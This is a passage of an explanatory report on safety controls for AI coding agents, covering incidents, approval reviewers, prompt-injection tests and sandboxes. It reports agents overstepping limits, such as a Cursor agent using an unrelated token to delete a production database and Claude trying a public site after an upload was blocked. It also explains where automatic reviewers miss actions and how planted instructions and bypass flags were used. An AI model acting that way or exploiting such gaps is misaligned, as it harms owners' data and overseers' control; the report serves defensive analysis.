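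Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that no customer contacted the company about the interruption and that the newspaper's claim of a second event is false.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. A role with too many permissions explains how the environment could be deleted, but not who or what deleted it, and Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro did. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to place the fault elsewhere. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so their version is hard to check.

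TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites an AWS spokesperson who said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it can take. This doesn't show which settings the engineers used that day. If they had turned authorization requests off, a flag or its equivalent may have contributed to the deletion; otherwise, somebody may have approved it.

Either way, a role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person must review that access before an engineer's tool can reach a live system.

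### A course platform torn down while its owner watched

The best-documented loss of early 2026 happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses at DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but his post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), describes a longer chain of decisions.

On 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Claude had recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

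Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building duplicates. When he noticed the long list of new resources, he stopped the process and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

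The agent then proposed using Terraform to remove everything in the state file, because that would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups he could see.

A permission prompt from Claude Code would probably have changed nothing, since he had already judged the step reasonable and nothing on his screen showed that the state file had changed. He doesn't name a skip-permission flag, but he later turned off automatic execution, so at least some commands had probably been running without prompts. His timeline also mentions an auto-approve command in Terraform, which normally asks for confirmation before it removes anything. A team can therefore keep every prompt in its coding agent on and still lose a confirmation step inside another program.

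AWS would have refused to delete the database if deletion protection had been on, and Grigorev enabled it afterwards. A separate setup for the new site would have kept the course platform out of reach. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables held 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

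### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent in the Cursor editor deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 with a single request that took nine seconds. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it had a problem with a credential. It looked for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file.

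PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted the database. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production data.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor's auto-run setting was on. If it was off and Cursor showed the request to a developer, the mention of a deletion should have stopped a careful reader in the middle of a staging task. But the request identified the volume only by a string of characters, so a developer who believed the volume belonged to staging could have approved it. The project's written rules against destructive actions didn't stop the agent, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

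Crane writes that every Railway token has full rights and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens limited to one project or environment already existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS unknowingly stored a credential far more powerful than its task required.

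People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. That delay would have saved the data even with the token exposed and nobody watching.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup. His customers spent a Saturday handing over rental cars without booking records while he rebuilt reservations from payment histories and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

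### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Two attacks in the summer of 2025 targeted coding agents already installed on developers' machines. The first failed because the attacker made a mistake.

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant with an extension for the VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's automated build system held a GitHub token with too many rights. An attacker obtained the token and added malicious code to the public project, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

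According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when a user opened the extension. A syntax error prevented it from working. AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments. The company replaced the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. It told users to remove the old version because the inactive code was still in it.

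AWS's advisory doesn't mention a skip-permission flag, so it doesn't show that this attack relied on one. Excessive access was clearly a cause, but it was a build system that had the access, not a coding agent. A token that couldn't write to the project would have stopped the attack at the start, and so would a person reviewing the change before release. Developers who installed the extension had little chance to catch the change, because it came from a publisher they had reason to trust.

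### The Nx packages

The attack on Nx a month later succeeded. Nx is a free tool for building software projects, with more than 3.5 million downloads a week (The Hacker News, 2025). On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx and several of its plugins on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. They had stolen a publishing token through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows (GCVE, 2025; Socket, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*).

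The code ran as soon as somebody installed an affected version. According to the Nx maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, it scanned the machine's files, collected credentials and posted them to GitHub under the victim's account. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) describes how the code also tried to use Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to find sensitive files, starting them with the flag that bypasses their protections.

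In this case the attacker turned the flag on, so a developer who had never used bypass mode could be affected as easily as one who used it every day. A company rule against the flag would not have helped unless something on the machine enforced it.

The flag made the search easier, but it wasn't necessary for the theft. Malicious code that runs with a developer's access can read and upload files without an AI tool, so locking down every agent on the machine would not have stopped the scanning and uploading that the maintainers describe. The published totals don't separate what the AI tools found from what the rest of the code collected.

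Researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. Weekly downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims, because npm removed the malicious versions about four hours after the first one appeared. At an even pace, about 90,000 downloads would occur in four hours, and many could have been of older, clean versions. However, Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that an Nx extension for VS Code installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims may never have chosen to install them.

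A safer workflow at Nx would have prevented the attack. Developers' best chance of protecting themselves was to install packages in an isolated environment that held no credentials. Victims could cancel and replace their stolen tokens, but they couldn't undo the publication of their files.

### The seven cases compared

The accidents ended better than the cases Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of which involved some permanent loss. Replit, AWS and Railway each helped a customer recover a database, in two cases from copies the customer couldn't see. Someone who loses a folder on a laptop usually has no company to help recover it. Lemkin and Crane also complained in public and quickly got a chief executive's attention, which a less visible customer may not get.

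In the table, "unknown" means that no public account settles the point. Every control listed except peer review would have worked without anyone having to read a prompt correctly.

| Case | Was a skip-permission flag on? | Error or attack | Control that would have stopped it | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | Unknown; no account mentions one | Error | Separate development and production databases | The database |
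| Home directory, December 2025 | Unknown; the report itself is unconfirmed | Error, as reported | A sandbox that limits writing to the project | Unknown |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Unknown | Error; Amazon disputes that AI caused it | A role without deletion rights, or peer review | The service, after about 13 hours; no reported data loss |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Unknown for Claude Code; Terraform's own confirmation was off | Error by both the owner and the agent | Deletion protection, or separate infrastructure | The database, after 24 hours |
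| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown | Error | A token limited to its purpose, or delayed deletion | The data, apparently in full |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | AWS mentions none; the code failed to run | Attack | A build token without write access | Nothing to recover |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Yes, set by the malicious code | Attack | A safer publishing workflow; for users, isolated installation without credentials | Owners could replace credentials, but not undo the leak |

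## Can an automatic reviewer replace the prompt?

An automatic reviewer can reasonably replace permission prompts for developers who would otherwise approve them unread or turn them off. The evidence doesn't support using one in place of a careful person on production systems. Anthropic reports that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had requested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests. Most of that difference comes from the tasks, and some comes from file edits that the reviewer never checks.

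### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order, which Anthropic documented in September 2026. It applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules first, though auto mode ignores broad allow rules. Narrow allow rules still apply, so if a developer has allowed `npm test`, that command never reaches the reviewer, whatever the project's test script contains.

If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review. Anthropic reasons that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a second model, and that developers can inspect the edits later through version control. Writes to protected paths such as `.git` still go to the reviewer. In an interactive session, Claude Code also asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the working folders.

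Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Fixing the failing tests took about three prompts in Manual mode. In auto mode, the edit runs without review, the reviewer checks the two test runs, and the developer sees no prompts.

The reviewer works in two steps. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block a tool call, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The model rereads the same text and reasons about it before making a final decision only if the first answer is "block". In Anthropic's spring test on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, the first step flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second step cut that to 0.4%.

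By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project that were configured when the session started. It blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and `terraform destroy`, among many other actions. From version 2.1.195, it also blocks the agent from starting another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

A user can lift many of these blocks by authorising the action, because the reviewer checks for authorisation. This makes auto mode usable, but it limits the protection against a user's own mistakes. Grigorev agreed when his agent proposed removing everything in the Terraform state file, and a reviewer might have treated that as authorisation. However, Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

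Users can also add limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the developer lifts the limit. But Claude Code doesn't save these limits as rules, so a limit may be lost if the message that set it is dropped when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### Why the reviewer doesn't receive tool results

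Claude Code sends the reviewer the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple reads and searches. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and leaves out all tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer receives the user's request to fix some tests and the command that sends passwords to an unknown address, but not the file. That is enough information to block the command. The instruction file is a weak point because it can arrive with a downloaded project.

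Anthropic also tested a version of the reviewer that received everything, which did worse on the company's set of overreaching actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The missing results can matter, though. If the agent lists the jobs on a shared cluster and picks one to cancel, the reviewer can't tell whose job it is. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes in version control, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewer. It also reports whether the destination of a push is public or private. When the reviewer still lacks a fact, its rules may require it to block the command. From version 2.1.205, for example, it blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the folder's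 name is in a variable whose value it can't determine.

A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still passes the text on. An attacker therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning and then get the resulting command past a reviewer that hasn't read the attacker's text.

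### What happens after repeated blocks

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. Claude Code tells the agent about the refusal, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

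After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Users can't change either threshold.

In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic's spring article said that Claude Code would end such a run once it reached a threshold, but by September the documentation said that Claude would keep working without the blocked action. An overnight job can therefore continue after a few false alarms. However, an agent that has followed a planted instruction can also keep trying, and the reviewer could miss any new attempt. Anthropic had described the thresholds as a backstop against this kind of persistence.

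### From an option to the default

Auto mode was optional when Anthropic introduced it in spring 2026. On 14 August, the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default on 25 September for interactive sessions that used outside cloud providers or had usage reporting turned off, and on 28 September for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) attributes the 28 September change to version 2.1.283, so a developer on an older version may still start in Manual mode. As described earlier, the default for some unattended runs changed on 29 September and changed back on 16 October. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that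 auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

A default that users or administrators have set takes precedence. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode.

By November, Anthropic ran some of the reviewing on its own servers. If a session had usage reporting or feature updates turned off, or went through a company's own gateway, the server sometimes couldn't check a call, and Claude Code fell back on a reviewer built into the program. Since 6 November, Claude Code prompts or refuses instead, unless someone sets a variable to keep the built-in reviewer. The change doesn't affect three large cloud providers. The tests by Anthropic, its contractors and Ji and colleagues predate this change.

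### The 17% figure

Anthropic calculated the 17% from 52 actions in its employees' sessions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards as going too far. The reviewer let about nine through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The set contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and the reviewer may do worse on subtler cases.

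In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

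Anthropic accepted more misses than it had to so that people would keep using the mode. The quick first step alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but at its false-alarm rate, a developer whose agent makes 200 harmless calls in a day would see 17 blocked, compared with about one under the full process.

The reviewer did better on actions that looked wrong regardless of what the user had asked for. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 11% of the obviously dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers.

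### Two tests that Anthropic arranged

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones the reviewer allowed. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received.

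Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it hadn't, so it probably overstates the improvement a little. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't studied, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those missed before and missed about 2% of those caught before, which is good evidence that the changes helped with new attacks too. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak spots, the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

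Anthropic commissioned a second test, on prompt injection, from Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios containing planted text meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking data or committing financial fraud. It ran each scenario ten times per model, for 720 attempts each, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that doesn't appear in the results.

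| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

If the average in the bypass mode row covers the same three models, about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded with no reviewer at all. The models themselves resisted nearly everything, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The zeros above that row are therefore weak evidence that the reviewer works, though the test is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks.

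It isn't a reason to use bypass mode either. An attacker who tuned the text against one of the newer models might succeed more often. Ten runs of one scenario are also weaker evidence than ten different scenarios would be. If the attack in each scenario tends to succeed or fail consistently, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. And the test covers only planted instructions, while Zhong and colleagues attributed far more public reports to the model's own wrong actions.

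The comparison with Codex has its own problems. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. The OpenAI model did worst on browser tasks. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Outside researchers have got harmful actions past reviewers of this kind.

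### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They named the exact target in some requests and wrote only that something "could use attention" in others.

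Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change, and the environment held very similar items that it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812 when two jobs had that number and only one belonged to the user. The agents worked in containers with simulated commands and made 253 changes in all.

| | Unauthorised changes | Let through | Authorised changes | Wrongly blocked |
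|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits it never judged | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Auto mode lets project edits run without review, so all 51 unauthorised edits went through. In most cases, the agent couldn't find the command it expected, so it edited a project file that recorded the state of the simulated system. In the test, removing an entry from that file counted as deleting the item. Editing a local list wouldn't delete a real file in cloud storage, so the test probably overstates this problem for storage. The test is more realistic for companies that describe their servers in project files and have a program apply every change automatically.

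Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the two sets of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents that people had noticed during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names, and the reviewer didn't receive the tool results it could have used to distinguish them. They say their rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

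More than half of the unauthorised changes (84 of 142) came from one kind of task, clearing out stored files, and auto mode let 78 of those 84 through. On the other three tasks, it missed 37 of 58, or 64%.

Still, the tasks were similar to Anthropic's own examples. Its spring article gave "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as vague requests where auto mode would block the agent's guess. In the independent test, the reviewer missed 17 of 22 unauthorised changes to branches and 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations.

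The researchers ran the same 128 requests in bypass mode. The agent completed 38 safely in that mode and 42 in auto mode, but each request ran only once per mode, so a difference this small could be chance. Most of the gain came from requests that involved restarting services. The reviewer stopped some unauthorised restarts in production, but it also blocked many restarts that the user had authorised.

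A language model decided which changes were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April, including by adding a rule against changes on a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named, so the current version may do better on these tasks. Until somebody repeats the test, a team shouldn't rely on auto mode to work out which of several similar resources an agent may touch.

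### Codex's Auto-review

Codex gives its reviewer, Auto-review, a narrower role. *Shall We Approve?* describes a default setup in which commands run inside the sandbox without review, and Auto-review judges only the agent's requests to go beyond it. For example, when the agent needs network access to install a charting library, Auto-review decides whether to allow it instead of the developer having to.

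If the agent tries to delete `~/photos`, the sandbox blocks the command, and the folder is at risk only if the agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox and the reviewer approves. In Claude Code without its sandbox, the reviewer is the main protection for that folder, which is lost if the reviewer wrongly approves the deletion. A Claude Code user can add a similar second layer by turning on the sandbox, which works alongside auto mode.

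Giving the reviewer a smaller job also leaves more actions unreviewed. Codex's reviewer never checks a shell command that destroys a week of work inside the project, because the sandbox permits it. *Shall We Approve?* left Auto-review out of its comparison because most of the harms in its tests happen inside the project and would never have reached the reviewer.

In Trajectory Labs' test, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% with Full Access to 5.83% with Auto-review. This drop is much larger than the same test could show for Claude Code. But Full Access also removes the sandbox limits, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

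### Running the command before judging it

*Shall We Approve?* presents CAPER, a research system from Singapore Management University. It runs a command first, then judges the result instead of the command's text.

CAPER keeps the agent in a container with no network access. When the agent proposes a command, CAPER saves a copy of the container, runs the command there, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which addresses it tried to contact. It summarizes this in a report, usually under one kilobyte, for a reviewing model. If the model approves the command, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the model rejects the command, CAPER restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

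In one case, a user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. The command also deleted three tables, but this wasn't visible in its text. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script.

The researchers used two sets of tasks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext, the second of which they built themselves. SABER has 682 development requests that can lead to harm such as a leaked password or a weakened security setting. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command damages a file, each paired with a task in which the same command is safe. The safe tasks show whether a reviewer is just blocking everything suspicious.

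| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | — |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode row doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships, because the researchers ran the real Claude Code program with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The second and third rows can still be compared fairly, since both used the same two models and differed only in the approval system. When the reviewer could see the effects, harm fell by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext, a set built around the weakness that CAPER addresses.

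Stricter reviewing didn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave CAPER's reviewing model the whole conversation but no report, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 17.6%, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous commands. The result also depends on a capable reviewing model. With a weaker one, the report greatly reduced false blocks, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

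The delay is modest. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, plus half a second for the container when the command was allowed. On SABER, however, agents safely finished 48.6% of tasks under CAPER, compared with 57.4% with no approval system, so some useful work was lost. Each system ran each task only once.

CAPER can undo only what happens inside the container. A command that changes a remote database takes effect before anyone can judge it, which is why the researchers cut off the network. CAPER would therefore not have helped with the analyst's `DELETE` statement. The paper also reports a single run, and the researchers didn't test CAPER against an attacker who knew about it and delayed a program's harmful behavior.

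## How much harm can a sandbox, container or virtual machine prevent?

Isolation keeps an agent from reaching files, network addresses and credentials outside the boundary as long as the boundary holds, whether the danger comes from a mistake, a planted instruction or the user. It does little to protect what the team puts inside, which nearly always includes the project. An agent inside the boundary can also damage a remote system if it has a working credential and a connection. What the team puts inside therefore usually matters more than whether it chooses a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

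Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, checks that compare an action with the user's wishes would find no mismatch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections work in this situation. The exercise took place before the release of auto mode, whose reviewer has a rule against sending secrets out.

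### What the vendors' condition requires

Anthropic's condition for bypass mode is an isolated environment without internet access, but most coding agents cannot work offline because the model runs in the cloud. In practice, the agent needs access to a short list of approved addresses. Anthropic publishes an example dev container (a container that an editor such as VS Code manages) with a firewall that blocks all other addresses. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, this setup suits unattended runs with the flag.

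A team that runs an agent in a container still has to decide which folders the agent can change and which credentials it can use. If the container includes the developer's home folder, a cloud login and an open internet connection, it offers little more protection than running the agent directly on the developer's laptop.

Isolation also doesn't change what the agent sends to the model. Any file it reads still goes to the model's provider.

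### Four kinds of boundary

**A sandbox around shell commands** is the easiest to set up. Claude Code's version works immediately on a Mac and needs two extra packages on Linux. As of autumn 2026, it ran on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. It doesn't cover the built-in file tools, hooks or MCP servers, so Anthropic says it isn't enough on its own for fully unattended runs.

Maintaining the sandbox mostly means managing exceptions for folders and addresses, and some tools, including Docker, don't work inside it. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports partly to sandboxes that didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor. The agent then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn it off.

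**A sandbox around the whole agent** also covers the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic's version, the sandbox runtime, was still in beta in autumn 2026. It blocks network access and nearly all file writes by default, so the user has to allow the project folder, the agent's settings folders and the network addresses the agent needs.

Those settings folders are a weak point because an agent that can write to them could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time somebody starts Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks some of these files, and Anthropic tells users to block the rest. On Linux, the runtime makes its list of blocked files at launch, so it doesn't protect the settings of a project that the agent downloads later. Somebody should check settings files after an unattended run.

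The host's kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits of both kinds of sandbox, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape.

**A container** has its own files, processes and network connections, but it normally shares the host's kernel. Its strength depends on its configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened example that removes special privileges, makes the system files read-only and blocks network access except through a proxy, a program outside the container that passes on permitted requests. A team has to maintain that configuration as well as the container's software.

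Some agents need to start containers, for example to test a service. Docker says doing this inside a container requires a privileged mode that dramatically weakens the container's isolation. Docker offers a free alternative that runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker.

gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's requests to the kernel itself, makes an escape harder. According to Anthropic, it barely slows pure computation, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. That could make it impractical for large builds.

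**A virtual machine** has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. The software that runs the virtual machine can also have flaws, and Anthropic says virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. Lightweight virtual machines can start in under 125 milliseconds. Maintaining a second operating system is a bigger burden than the startup time.

Anthropic had two other problems with running Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, in a virtual machine. The agent originally ran entirely inside it, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out, and only the code that the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Customers' security teams also found that the monitoring software on their computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export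 event logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring.

| Boundary | What it separates | What it shares with the host | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | Commands and the processes they start | The kernel; file tools, hooks and MCP servers run on the host | Low: exceptions for folders and addresses |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Commands, file tools, hooks and local MCP servers | The kernel and the folders the user lists | Low: the same exceptions, plus the agent's own files |
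| Container | Files, processes and network connections | The kernel and any host folders the user adds | Medium: container software, firewall and updates |
| Virtual machine | The whole operating system, including the kernel | Any host folders the user adds | High: a second operating system and separate monitoring |

A vendor can also host the virtual machine. The team then has nothing to maintain, but a copy of the code is stored on the vendor's servers.

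Isolation can fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents in a supposedly isolated test attacked another company's systems. Outsiders also struggle to judge how strong a product's isolation is. Willison (2026) often complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, though he praised Anthropic's account of its own sandboxing.

Still, none of the accidents described earlier depended on a kernel flaw. For ordinary work on a company's own code, removing an unnecessary credential from a container will probably prevent more harm than replacing the container with a virtual machine. A virtual machine's stronger boundary is more useful for running code from strangers, who might try to break out.

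### How far sandboxing reduces prompts

Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox. Prompts fell because commands can run without approval inside the sandbox, and the user gets a prompt when a command needs something outside it.

Anthropic doesn't say how many employees or sessions it counted, or what they were working on. Its engineers may also have configured the sandbox better than most customers would. The 84% measures interruptions, not harm. Some of the missing prompts could have warned of damage that the sandbox permits inside the project.

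Tests by Zhong and colleagues are consistent with this. On simple file tasks inside a project, Codex, with its sandbox on, needed no approvals, while Claude Code averaged 0.8 per task. On files outside the project, Codex averaged 0.8 and Claude Code 1.1. The two products differ in other ways, so the tests don't isolate the effect of sandboxing, but the gap was larger inside the project, as we would expect from Anthropic's explanation.

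### NVIDIA's three required controls

NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. All three are aimed at planted instructions, but they also limit mistakes.

The first is to block network connections except to known addresses. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads the agent can make it send out secrets or open a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers can look up internet addresses, because even a lookup can carry data out.

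The second is to block writing outside the project folder. A developer's home directory holds not only the terminal's start-up files but also files that determine where programs send data, which an attacker could change to redirect that data. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce this limit, with a company-wide list of sensitive files that no user can approve changes to.

The third is to stop the agent from changing configuration files for coding agents, even inside the project. These files can contain hooks and commands that start MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. If the agent adds a malicious hook and somebody publishes the project, everyone who downloads it could be affected. NVIDIA says only a person editing these files by hand should be able to change them, so an approval prompt isn't enough.

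Claude Code had a related problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, opening a downloaded project ran a hook from its settings file before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

Codex's default sandbox came close to meeting all three requirements in May 2026. According to OpenAI, it limited network access and file writes, and kept Codex's own settings folder read-only. Other tools' settings can remain exposed, though. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing an editor's security settings through files in the project.

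Claude Code's bypass mode removes the check on protected paths, so it fails the third requirement unless something else enforces it. A team can enforce that requirement by making the files in those paths read-only in the container.

NVIDIA recommends blocking any action its rules don't cover unless a user approves it. In an unattended run, the action has to stay blocked. Bypass mode runs most tool calls without asking for approval, so the operating system or container has to do any blocking.

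### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA also recommends six further controls.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block reading outside the project | The agent can't search the machine for secrets or for information that would help an attacker |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible | Hooks and MCP servers otherwise run with the developer's access |
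| Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example in a virtual machine | A flaw in the host's kernel is harder to exploit |
| Require approval every time an action crosses the boundary | An approval for one purpose could otherwise cover a harmful use later |
| Supply secrets only where a task needs them, without showing them to the agent | The agent can't leak a secret it never receives |
| Limit how long a sandbox lasts | Old sandboxes accumulate code and secrets |

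In May 2026, the default sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex did not meet the first recommendation because both let commands read files almost anywhere. Claude Code also did not meet the fourth because, according to Anthropic, users could permanently approve an address when prompted.

Following the fourth recommendation strictly could bring back the fatigue that sandboxes are meant to reduce. A team can avoid some of this fatigue by approving a few narrowly defined addresses in advance and blocking the rest without asking. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, again recommends sandboxing, network limits and careful handling of secrets, along with access controls.

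### Approved addresses and hidden credentials

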